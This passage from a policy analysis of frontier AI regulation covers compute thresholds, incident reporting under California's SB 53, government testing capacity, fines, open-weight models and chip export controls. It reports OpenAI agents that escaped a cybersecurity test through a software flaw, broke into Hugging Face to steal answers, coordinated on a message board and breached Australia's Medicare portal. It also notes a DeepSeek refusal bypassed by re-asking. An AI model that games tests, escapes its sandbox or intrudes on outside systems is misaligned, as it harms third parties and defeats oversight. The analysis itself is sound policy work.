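So in one month, Fenwick could use as much computing to run Jackdaw as California's threshold sets for training. It could run the model for a long time on one hard problem, or run thousands of copies that divide up the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less computing to train. The attack on Hugging Face supports their doubt, since about 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

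Training compute is easy to measure, so legislators use it as a proxy for danger, which works as long as the two rise and fall together. The US rule on reporting large cash transactions shows what happens when a proxy stops tracking what it stands for. The Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972, when that was enough for two new cars, and today it buys a used one. Because the threshold stayed the same as prices rose, the rule came to cover transactions worth much less in real terms, without anyone deciding that it should. Banks and other businesses now file around 20 million reports a year.

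Inflation makes the cash rule cover too much, but a fixed compute threshold can cover too much and too little at the same time. Cheaper chips bring ordinary models above it, while better training methods let dangerous ones stay below. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that only a few models were thought to exceed 10^26 operations. The latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek did not exceed that level, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American ones.

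The thresholds still cover the best models, which now take about 10^27 operations to train. The first models they miss are those slightly behind the frontier, such as Jackdaw. Missing those models is tolerable if the worst dangers appear only at the frontier, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better one comes out.

### What can the regulator see before release?

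From March to May, nobody outside Fenwick can use Jackdaw, but Fenwick's engineers rely on it every day. They might have it write code, run experiments or, in an example from Ball and Ramakrishnan, make money on the financial markets. A rule that applies only at release would not cover any of this use.

Current laws do a bit better than that. In the EU, developers must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains. California requires large developers to report regularly to the state on their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the law firm O’Melveny. (Fenwick would not have to include Jackdaw, which is below the threshold.)

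But the developer writes these reports itself. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding European duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check what developers claim about their computing use and test results. Checking would help even if every developer were honest. Fenwick might sincerely report that Jackdaw can't reach the internet from its test machines, and be wrong because of a software flaw that only Jackdaw has found. OpenAI's agents got out through a flaw like that.

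SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to regulators within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury (National Law Review). While taking a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers, but a state official told legislators in August 2026 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local explains that the law covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, such as physical injury or dangerously deceptive behavior.

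The best-known AI safety incident to date did not trigger SB 53, the best-known American AI safety law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Senator Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. OpenAI has since called for strengthening SB 53.

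This weakens one of the main arguments for starting with transparency. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues, as Anthropic did, that laws like SB 53 can produce the evidence for better rules later. That is sensible, but such laws have to collect evidence when something important happens. *Trust but Verify* itself recommends that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

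Defining a serious incident is hard. An overly broad definition brings the agency thousands of trivial reports, and an overly narrow one brings none. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites a discouraging precedent. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents count.

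#### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

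California's 15-day reporting deadline would have helped Australia very little, because developers send their reports to the state's emergency office, not to the owners of the computers that an agent entered. If OpenAI had discovered the breach on June 30, it would have had to report it to that office by July 15. Australian officials would then have had to rely on California to pass on the news.

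The deadline also starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that rarely checks its logs gets more time. Outsiders may struggle to prove when a company should have known. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May, but the outside investigators it admitted after the Hugging Face attack could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

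A better rule would start the reporting period when a developer has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and would require the developer to warn the victim first. The victim can usually do the most to limit the damage, by changing passwords or disconnecting a server.

### Does anyone have time to test it?

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require CAISI, the US government's testing center, to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once the center was ready to do so. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a model. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, for example because of a staff shortage, the developer could release the model without penalty.

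Khan points out that this requirement would bind developers only "in proportion to CAISI’s capacity". Suppose Congress adopts the blueprint with a 45-day deadline, and the law covers Jackdaw. Fenwick submits the model on April 1. Two other developers submitted models in March, so CAISI's biologists don't start testing Jackdaw until May 6. The deadline passes on May 16 with half of the tests unfinished, and Fenwick starts selling the model the same day. The requirement is therefore weakest when developers submit several powerful models at once.

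Even if the biologists finish and find something alarming, Fenwick can still sell Jackdaw, provided it publishes the finding. Khan thinks disclosure and liability for severe harm can work for most risks but not for catastrophes, since a lawsuit can't undo an epidemic. OpenAI left out a power to block releases because it thinks CAISI should inform decisions and developers should remain responsible for them. That avoids giving one government office control over what people may publish, but it also removes the only step that could stop a dangerous release.

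If five developers each released a new model every eight weeks, CAISI would have about 33 models a year to test. With the $10 million budget mentioned earlier, it could spend about $300,000 on each if it did nothing else. Khan says a draft bill in the House of Representatives implies a budget of about $100 million a year. That would allow about $3 million per model.

Khan expects most of the money to be spent on staff and on secure facilities for classified work, since testing a model takes far less computing than training one. If an expert costs $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, $100 million would pay for at most 200, which might be enough to test 33 models properly. It would be harder to find 200 people who can do the work and would rather work for the government than for Fenwick.

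The EU's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that fewer than half worked on regulation and compliance (34) or AI safety (38). The Commission has asked for 38 more people, subject to the 2027 budget. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

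If the safety team split its staff equally among ten developers, each would get fewer than four people. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for strong enforcement, told Soares that the office should focus on the few companies with the most capable models. That is good advice, and it makes the job look difficult but not hopeless.

Money is the easiest part of the problem to fix, because developers could pay for the tests. Under a similar arrangement, American drug companies have paid fees since 1992 to fund reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide on new drugs by set dates. A $3 million fee would be trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model.

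A missed deadline need not mean automatic approval. If FDA reviewers run late, the drug stays off the market. Khan suggests a compromise for AI, in which testers who miss a deadline would get a limited extension. Developers would lose some weeks of sales, but they would also have a reason to support a bigger budget for the agency.

Deadlines can still make reviews worse. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons. The FDA disputed the analysis, but it is plausible that reviewers miss problems when they rush to finish.

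Test results also have limits that more money can't entirely remove. A model may behave differently under test than in ordinary use. If Fenwick retrains Jackdaw in June, someone has to decide whether the May results still apply. OpenAI's blueprint calls for clear thresholds for retesting, but nobody has set them. If every small update required a retest, the 33 tests a year could become hundreds.

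### What does the developer stand to lose?

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In the EU, the maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph adds that a developer that refuses to provide information or access faces a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million.

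Anthropic is a useful test case because it has published its revenue. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), it took in $17 billion in the three months to September 2026. That is about $185 million a day, or $7.7 million an hour.

| Maximum fine | Amount for Anthropic | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
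| EU, refusing information, fined in 2026 | About $56 million | 7 hours |
| EU, breaking the main rules, fined in 2026 | About $170 million | 22 hours |
| EU, breaking the main rules, fined in 2027 | About $1.5 billion | 8 days |

The European amounts are estimates. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion a year at that rate, and 3 percent of that is about $170 million. For 2026, the growth rates Fortune reported imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first three quarters. Another $17 billion in the fourth quarter would bring the year's total to $50 billion, and 3 percent of that is $1.5 billion.

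A fine for the same conduct could be about nine times larger if the Commission imposed it in 2027 instead of 2026, because the fine depends on the previous year's turnover. That works well for a car company, whose sales change slowly, but it greatly reduces the penalty for a company growing twelvefold in a year. Legislators could easily fix this by using turnover from the most recent four quarters.

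California's maximum penalty is too small to deter a large developer by itself, though penalties for several violations would add up, and a finding that a company broke its safety promises could help people suing it. The EU also has a stronger power than fining. Christoph explains that the Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If Fenwick risked losing its European customers for three months, it would probably take that more seriously than a fine worth a day's revenue.

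### What have regulators done so far?

By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, California had not announced any fines under the law. The first prominent accusation came in February, when an AI watchdog group said OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore possibly the law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

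The Hugging Face attack drew a stronger response. California's attorney general announced an investigation, and on August 24 the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI. Alabama isn't one of the three states with a frontier AI law, so a state can evidently demand information from an AI company without one.

The EU's enforcement powers took effect on August 2. The Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice". Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes the first reported use of these powers, in which the Commission asked several developers it did not name about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had broken into other organizations' computers. Uuk reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been,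 where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. This is much faster than its case about scam ads on Facebook, but January would still be about six months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

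The Commission may also lack the power to act, because the AI Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the act covered them. If the act does not cover such incidents, a developer could comply fully with the European rules while its unreleased agents broke into other companies. Legislators would then need to amend the exemption so that it no longer covers research models that affect people outside the company.

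### Covering the company instead of the model

The most direct way to keep Jackdaw from falling below a threshold is to stop relying on the model's size. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law, with the $1 billion spending trigger described earlier, would cover Fenwick, every model it trained, however small, and every copy it ran internally. Legislators would also find it easier to track a few companies' spending than changes in model design.

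Michigan legislators have proposed a version with lower thresholds, House Bill 4668. According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the bill would apply to a company that met two spending tests, $100 million over the previous year and $5 million for at least one model.

Spending is a proxy too, so it can also become outdated. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. An ability that takes a billion-dollar company today might then be within reach of a company with a tenth of the computing budget, which would not be covered by Ball and Ramakrishnan's law. A company could also try to stay below the spending threshold by moving research into a subsidiary or disputing what counts as research. Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate part of this by suggesting that a law could treat closely related companies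 as one.

A law could use both triggers, covering everything the biggest developers do and any model from a smaller company that shows clear signs of danger. Participants in Toner and Fist's workshops suggested other signs, including scores on specific tests and how many people use a model. Combining criteria would make the law longer and harder to follow, but developers would find it harder to avoid every one of them.

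### Letting an agency update the threshold

If a law keeps a compute threshold, someone has to be able to change it. An early version of SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model from 2027, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 is more cautious. The state's Department of Technology must review the relevant developments every year, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and can then advise the legislature, which has to pass another law to change the definition.

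The EU gives the Commission more freedom. It can amend the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, and it can bring a particular model under the stricter rules even if it is below the threshold. The second power is probably more useful, because officials could apply it to Jackdaw without finding a new threshold that suits every developer.

A US federal agency that wanted to change a binding threshold would normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments and justify its decision. A 2009 Government Accountability Office study of 16 federal rules found that they took about four years on average. If the computing power needed for a given AI capability halves every eight months, it falls 64-fold in four years.

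Khan warns, though, that an agency that keeps revising its standards is continuously open to influence from whichever company knows the most about the technology, and the procedure's public consultation makes that influence easier to spot. Congress could let the agency make quick, temporary changes that would lapse after a year unless the agency completed the full procedure.

California may soon consider a bill that goes much further. SB 27, introduced on December 7, would limit the computing developers use for AI research and might also limit how fast capabilities advance, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The government would change those limits over time. Mowshowitz, a commentator who supports much stricter rules, wrote that a year earlier he would have been too worried about officials applying such a bill badly to endorse it. That risk remains, and giving an agency more power to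 change the rules makes the result depend more on the people running it.

### Putting more people on the job

Embedded evaluators would help most with oversight before a model's release. An evaluator working inside Fenwick would know in March that engineers were using Jackdaw, even if the next report to the state omitted it. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that California legislators want to place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Mowshowitz also describes AB 1, a bill by Bauer-Kahan to strengthen SB 53.

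Such a law should let evaluators choose what to examine, subject to rules about trade secrets. The investigators who gained access to OpenAI discovered a lot, but they had agreed to leave out the company's own response. If developers can set the scope of an inspection, they can keep evaluators away from whatever would embarrass them most.

Licensed private auditors could add capacity, but Khan notes that hardly any qualified ones exist. Governments usually rely on private assessors when there is too much work for officials. With about five frontier developers, government testers might be quicker to set up and more independent than private ones. If the number of models keeps growing, a mixture may work better, with officials testing the most dangerous abilities and private firms checking matters such as security.

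The way auditors are paid also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues described in 2013, a random group of factories instead had auditors who were randomly assigned and paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

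An AI law could copy this by having the regulator collect fees from developers and assign the auditors. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. A second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney and get roughly the same reading, but two competent testers might disagree about whether Jackdaw gives a beginner dangerous help with a virus. So few firms audit AI that assigning them at random might also mean choosing between two.

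### Using AI to regulate AI

OpenAI's blueprint suggests using AI to help carry out assessments, which could save a small agency a lot of time. An AI system could try thousands of ways around Jackdaw's safeguards overnight, then compare the results with the previous version's, so human testers could start with the most worrying changes. It could also search an agent's logs after an incident. In the OpenAI case, around 1,200 agents found the message board they used to communicate, which would leave a lot for a person to read.

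A regulator would have to choose its tools carefully. If it examined Jackdaw with another Fenwick model, the two models might have the same blind spots, and Fenwick would know exactly how the tool worked. The regulator could reduce these problems by using models from several developers and by planting known faults to see whether the tools found them.

Better tools may not be enough if models become technically harder to monitor. Uuk says the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that this is happening with new frontier models. AI could also shorten a test from six weeks to a few days, but an official would still have to decide whether the results justified keeping Jackdaw off the market, and be ready to defend that decision in court.

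## Whether rules can reach open-weight models and developers abroad

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic bar foreign nationals from Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company restricts who may use it. In November a Beijing company, Moonshot AI, let anyone in the world download its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute found Kimi about as good as Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated company networks. The order applied to Anthropic, but within five months foreigners could download a model with comparable hacking ability for free.

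Likewise, an American law on frontier AI could stop an American developer like Fenwick, but not Moonshot, from releasing a dangerous model.

### Models that nobody can recall

Developers can't recall published weights, and people can remove a model's safeguards, often with a little more training. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, testers got past the refusal by asking again, without any retraining. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any tasks in AISI's later tests.

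So it matters how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by taking an open model's score on a broad index of tests and finding when a public closed model first reached it. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model had 368. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also gives separate estimates for hacking, where the gap is wider.

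| Estimate | Ability compared | Best open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 (Chinese) | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (Chinese) | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese) | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (best American) | 6 months |

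In 2023, Suleyman estimated the gap at two to three years. The gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so any figure depends on when it was measured. All of these figures also leave out unreleased models, so the closed labs' lead is probably longer.

Even a steady gap can be a problem, because open models keep getting more capable. In July, CAISI (2026) and AISI tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. It never gained full control of a program in 41 tests, whereas the American models did so in about 20. K3.1 Pro came out three months later, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach that level.

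On one small simulated network, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. That is too few attempts to tell which model is better. Each success with K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so a well-run bank would be harder to break into. Neither model got into AISI's hardest network, which two closed OpenAI models had already compromised.

### What Moonshot took out

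Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before publishing it, after noticing that the ability kept growing with further training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the fullest account of this work, Moonshot traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security tasks among the problems it rewarded the model for solving. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

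It then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Moonshot gave it three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports scores for other open models on the same test:

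| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The score rose by 57.2 points from K3 to the unreleased version. The removals lowered it by 9.5 points, or about a sixth of that gain. The effect is small, probably because finding a flaw in a program is so similar to fixing one that a good coding model learns a lot about hacking anyway.

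Removing training data may work better for biology, where the danger depends more on specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that small models trained without material related to biological weapons did not easily recover the knowledge, even after further training on 300 million word fragments of such material. But these models could still use the facts if someone pasted them into the conversation.

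Moonshot says it doesn't want open weights to extend what the best AI systems can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier objected in October that outsiders couldn't check the comparison, but AISI's tests have since supported it, putting K3.1 Pro level with the best closed models of June. Not extending what the best systems can do is still a fairly weak safety principle, because a developer that follows it can publish any ability once a closed competitor's model has it.

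No American or European rule required Moonshot to publish its before-and-after comparison, which is very useful. A transparency rule could require one from every developer.

A US ban on publishing powerful weights would also have trouble reaching developers abroad. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. A ban would bind Amazon, whose model is about three months behind Moonshot's, and leave American companies that want an open model with only Chinese ones. It would also hurt defenders who use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

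Governments have a little more control over where people run these models. K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters. If each takes half a byte, the model needs 1.5 terabytes of memory, about as much as 19 Nvidia H100 chips have. Few criminals own that much hardware, so most would have to rent it, and a law could require cloud companies to watch for attacks. This would help for a while, but Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier models within a year.

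### Whether chips are still a chokepoint

Scharre's argument for regulating AI through its hardware implies that governments can control who trains the best models, even if they can't control copies of them. Chinese developers are a good test of this because the United States has restricted their access to advanced chips since 2022.

The controls have probably left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. American companies also had more money to spend, so the controls don't explain the whole difference. China's own chips haven't filled the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent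 by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the shortfall to controls on chip-making equipment, which have kept China's main chip manufacturer on a process that its Taiwanese competitor introduced in 2018.

The controls have been much worse at keeping particular chips out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power. The researchers started with court cases and press investigations, which added up to nearly 300,000. They then had to guess what share of smuggling is detected, and allowed for between 10 and 80 percent. A separate estimate, based on how many dealers sell the chips in China and how much each sells, was somewhat higher.

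To see what those chips could do, assume as before that a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. In 100 days (8.64 million seconds) it does about 3.5 × 10^21, so the number of chips needed to reach California's threshold in that time is:

10^26 / (3.5 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000

A tenth of the lowest smuggling estimate would therefore be enough. A model at today's frontier, around 10^27 operations, would take about 290,000 chips. Smugglers sell to many buyers, so any one developer is unlikely to have that many, but several could have 29,000.

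Inspections haven't solved the problem. On December 8, 2026, the US Justice Department charged a Chinese executive who, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026), worked on behalf of the company Megaspeed. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) describes an alleged trick in which American inspectors saw replica servers after the real ones had left for China. No court has yet decided whether this happened. Trade figures also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

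Chinese companies don't always need to smuggle chips, because renting them in foreign data centers is generally legal. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds that domestic firms and rented foreign computing supply most of China's computing power. The United States has also allowed some sales again. The Institute for Progress reports that Nvidia was restarting production of its H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, for Chinese customers. A government that allows chip sales to a rival for commercial reasons can hardly also use those chips to control what the rival trains.

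Developers who are short of chips also learn to use fewer. Fortune (2026) reports that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said being unable to add computing power "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency." Developers can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and of having restricted Nvidia chips. If the distillation claim is right, Moonshot benefited from American developers' research in a way that chip controls could not have prevented.

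Scharre was right that hardware is easier to control than software, and the controls have given American developers a lead. But he also wanted authorities to track the chips and know who was using them, as a licensing system requires. Authorities lack that information for hundreds of thousands of chips in China and for many that Chinese companies rent elsewhere.

### Koonin's three constraints

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the US Energy Department, thinks a treaty would fare no better. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their own borders, but doubts that they can limit the development of more capable AI worldwide. He gives three reasons for this doubt.

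Koonin starts with verification. Making a nuclear weapon takes enrichment plants and special materials, which inspectors can visit and measure. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but a company that makes DNA to order can check for dangerous sequences, and a country that vaccinated its own people before an attack would leave traces. He thinks AI leaves no such traces, because a data center that trains a model looks like one that forecasts the weather. A government could therefore cheat on a treaty without much fear of discovery.

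Koonin's next reason is that countries keep promises only when doing so requires little sacrifice. He cites the climate agreements, which have cut emissions much less than their signatories intended. AI also brings military power, so the temptation to cheat would grow as AI improved. Democracies would comply publicly, while authoritarian governments could treat compliance as optional. A treaty might then slow only the countries he would prefer to have in the lead.

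The last constraint is AI's usefulness. A limit on AI could delay cancer diagnosis, new drugs and better harvests, whereas few people felt a loss when their country didn't build nuclear weapons. Koonin expects that doctors, farmers and software developers would press governments to abandon even a signed treaty.

The verification argument is weaker than it looks for frontier models. Koonin's example of training that nobody could detect is a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each word fragment. With 15 trillion fragments, that is about 6 × 10^24 operations, less than a hundredth of what a leading model takes. The 290,000 chips for a frontier model would use roughly 400 megawatts, as much electricity as 300,000 American homes. Koonin suggests a laboratory might be in a bedroom, but nobody could hide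 an operation of that size there. As training gets cheaper, though, the smaller model will matter more and his argument will get stronger.

The second constraint is his strongest argument, but it doesn't rule out every agreement. The 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer succeeded because substitutes were fairly cheap and because its members stopped trading those chemicals with countries that stayed out. This fits Koonin's rule and suggests that negotiators should try to make compliance cheap and cheating expensive. The third constraint is a strong argument against a permanent cap on AI, but a much weaker one against a six-week test, which would delay a cancer diagnosis tool only slightly.

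Koonin still thinks governments should act. He wants American developers to keep records of their tests and incidents for a government body to inspect, much as bank examiners inspect banks' records. He also wants governments to strengthen their defenses, fund research into how models work, and seek narrow agreements, for example against using AI to design biological weapons or attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. He opposes rules that slow only Western developers. That objection applies mainly to pacing, and it is a serious problem for Amodei's 60- to 90-day waiting period because the closed models' public lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days.

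### What one country could check in another

A government could find most large data centers without anyone's permission, because satellite images show the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Epoch AI, a private group, has estimated that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. But Koonin is right that finding a data center doesn't reveal what its chips are doing.

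Inspectors would first have to count the chips. Looking at the chips isn't enough, as the alleged replica servers show. An inspector could send each chip a hard calculation and time the answer, which an empty box couldn't give. The timing of messages can also reveal where a chip is. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so if a message goes from Singapore to a chip and the reply returns within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. That means it could be in Malaysia but not in mainland China.

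Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that each chip should occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training, so that inspectors could find out what the chips were computing. The developer would keep a full account of its training runs. Inspectors would choose some chips at random, read their records and repeat small pieces of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. The developer wouldn't have to publish its model, but inspectors would need secure equipment that both governments trusted.

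They wouldn't need to check many chips. Suppose a country declares 300,000 chips and secretly uses 1 percent of them to train a forbidden model. If inspectors examine 300 at random, the chance that they miss all the cheating chips is:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

They would catch the cheating 95 percent of the time. In 100 days, those 3,000 secret chips could do only about 10^25 operations, far fewer than training a frontier model takes. The method fails if the country has undeclared chips, so smuggling makes a treaty harder to verify as well as weakening export controls. The method also assumes that nobody can forge the records, and engineers have not yet shown that they can prevent forgery by a government that controls the building.

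A treaty could plausibly limit the size of training runs, and perhaps enforce a waiting period between them. But inspectors could not detect a researcher thinking of a better training method or see what someone does with a copy of a finished model, so they could not verify a promise never to use AI for hacking. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to admit inspectors, though both allow similar international inspections of chemical plants.

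### What national rules can still do

Every estimate in the table above puts closed models ahead of open-weight ones. The most dangerous abilities have so far appeared first at a few companies, most of them American, so a regulator who can test those companies' models can find such abilities before they appear elsewhere. Koonin warns that a developer could move abroad to escape supervision. That would be difficult for a company with hundreds of thousands of chips in American data centers, and American export controls would apply if it tried to take the chips with it.

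A warning that comes months ahead is useful if people act on it. Martin reports that AI companies have told the US government about discoveries that affect some encryption now in use, and that Anthropic has blocked all its customers from using Claude for work on breaking encryption. Moonshot couldn't block such work on a model that runs on other people's computers. Banks and governments can change their encryption before someone uses an open model to make similar discoveries. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models in 2027.

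A four-month warning is less useful to slow organizations. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could read security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A hospital that installs updates twice a year might not benefit from the warning at all. Biological threats are harder still to defend against, because human bodies can't be patched like software. But four months would be enough to order every company that makes DNA to screen its customers' orders, if legislators had a bill ready.

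A large market can also bind foreign companies. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in Europe, including Moonshot, and the act's exemption for open-source models doesn't cover the most powerful ones. Moonshot also has foreign business it could lose. Fortune reports that the American coding company Cursor used one of Moonshot's Kimi models to help build its own, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for some of its simpler work. A law could forbid such companies from using models that haven't passed certain tests.

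This would give Moonshot a reason to have its models tested, but it wouldn't affect people who already ignore the law. In January 2025 Italy's data protection regulator blocked the DeepSeek chatbot over privacy concerns. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights.

China has its own rules, some of which are quite demanding. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company should keep at least 2,000 test questions for its chatbot. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it shouldn't answer, and no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions it should answer. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label text and pictures made by AI.

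But these rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do little about a company that publishes weights for foreigners to download. A government framework from September 2025 lists loss of control and help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons among the risks of AI, but it is not binding.

China has a reason to go further, since criminals can use Kimi K3.1 Pro against Chinese hospitals as easily as American ones. Each country could pass a law requiring developers to test powerful models for a few dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. This would avoid much of Koonin's verification problem, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, as AISI did with Kimi, so neither government would have to let inspectors in. But a government would discover a violation only after the weights were public, when it could at most deter the developer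 from repeating it.
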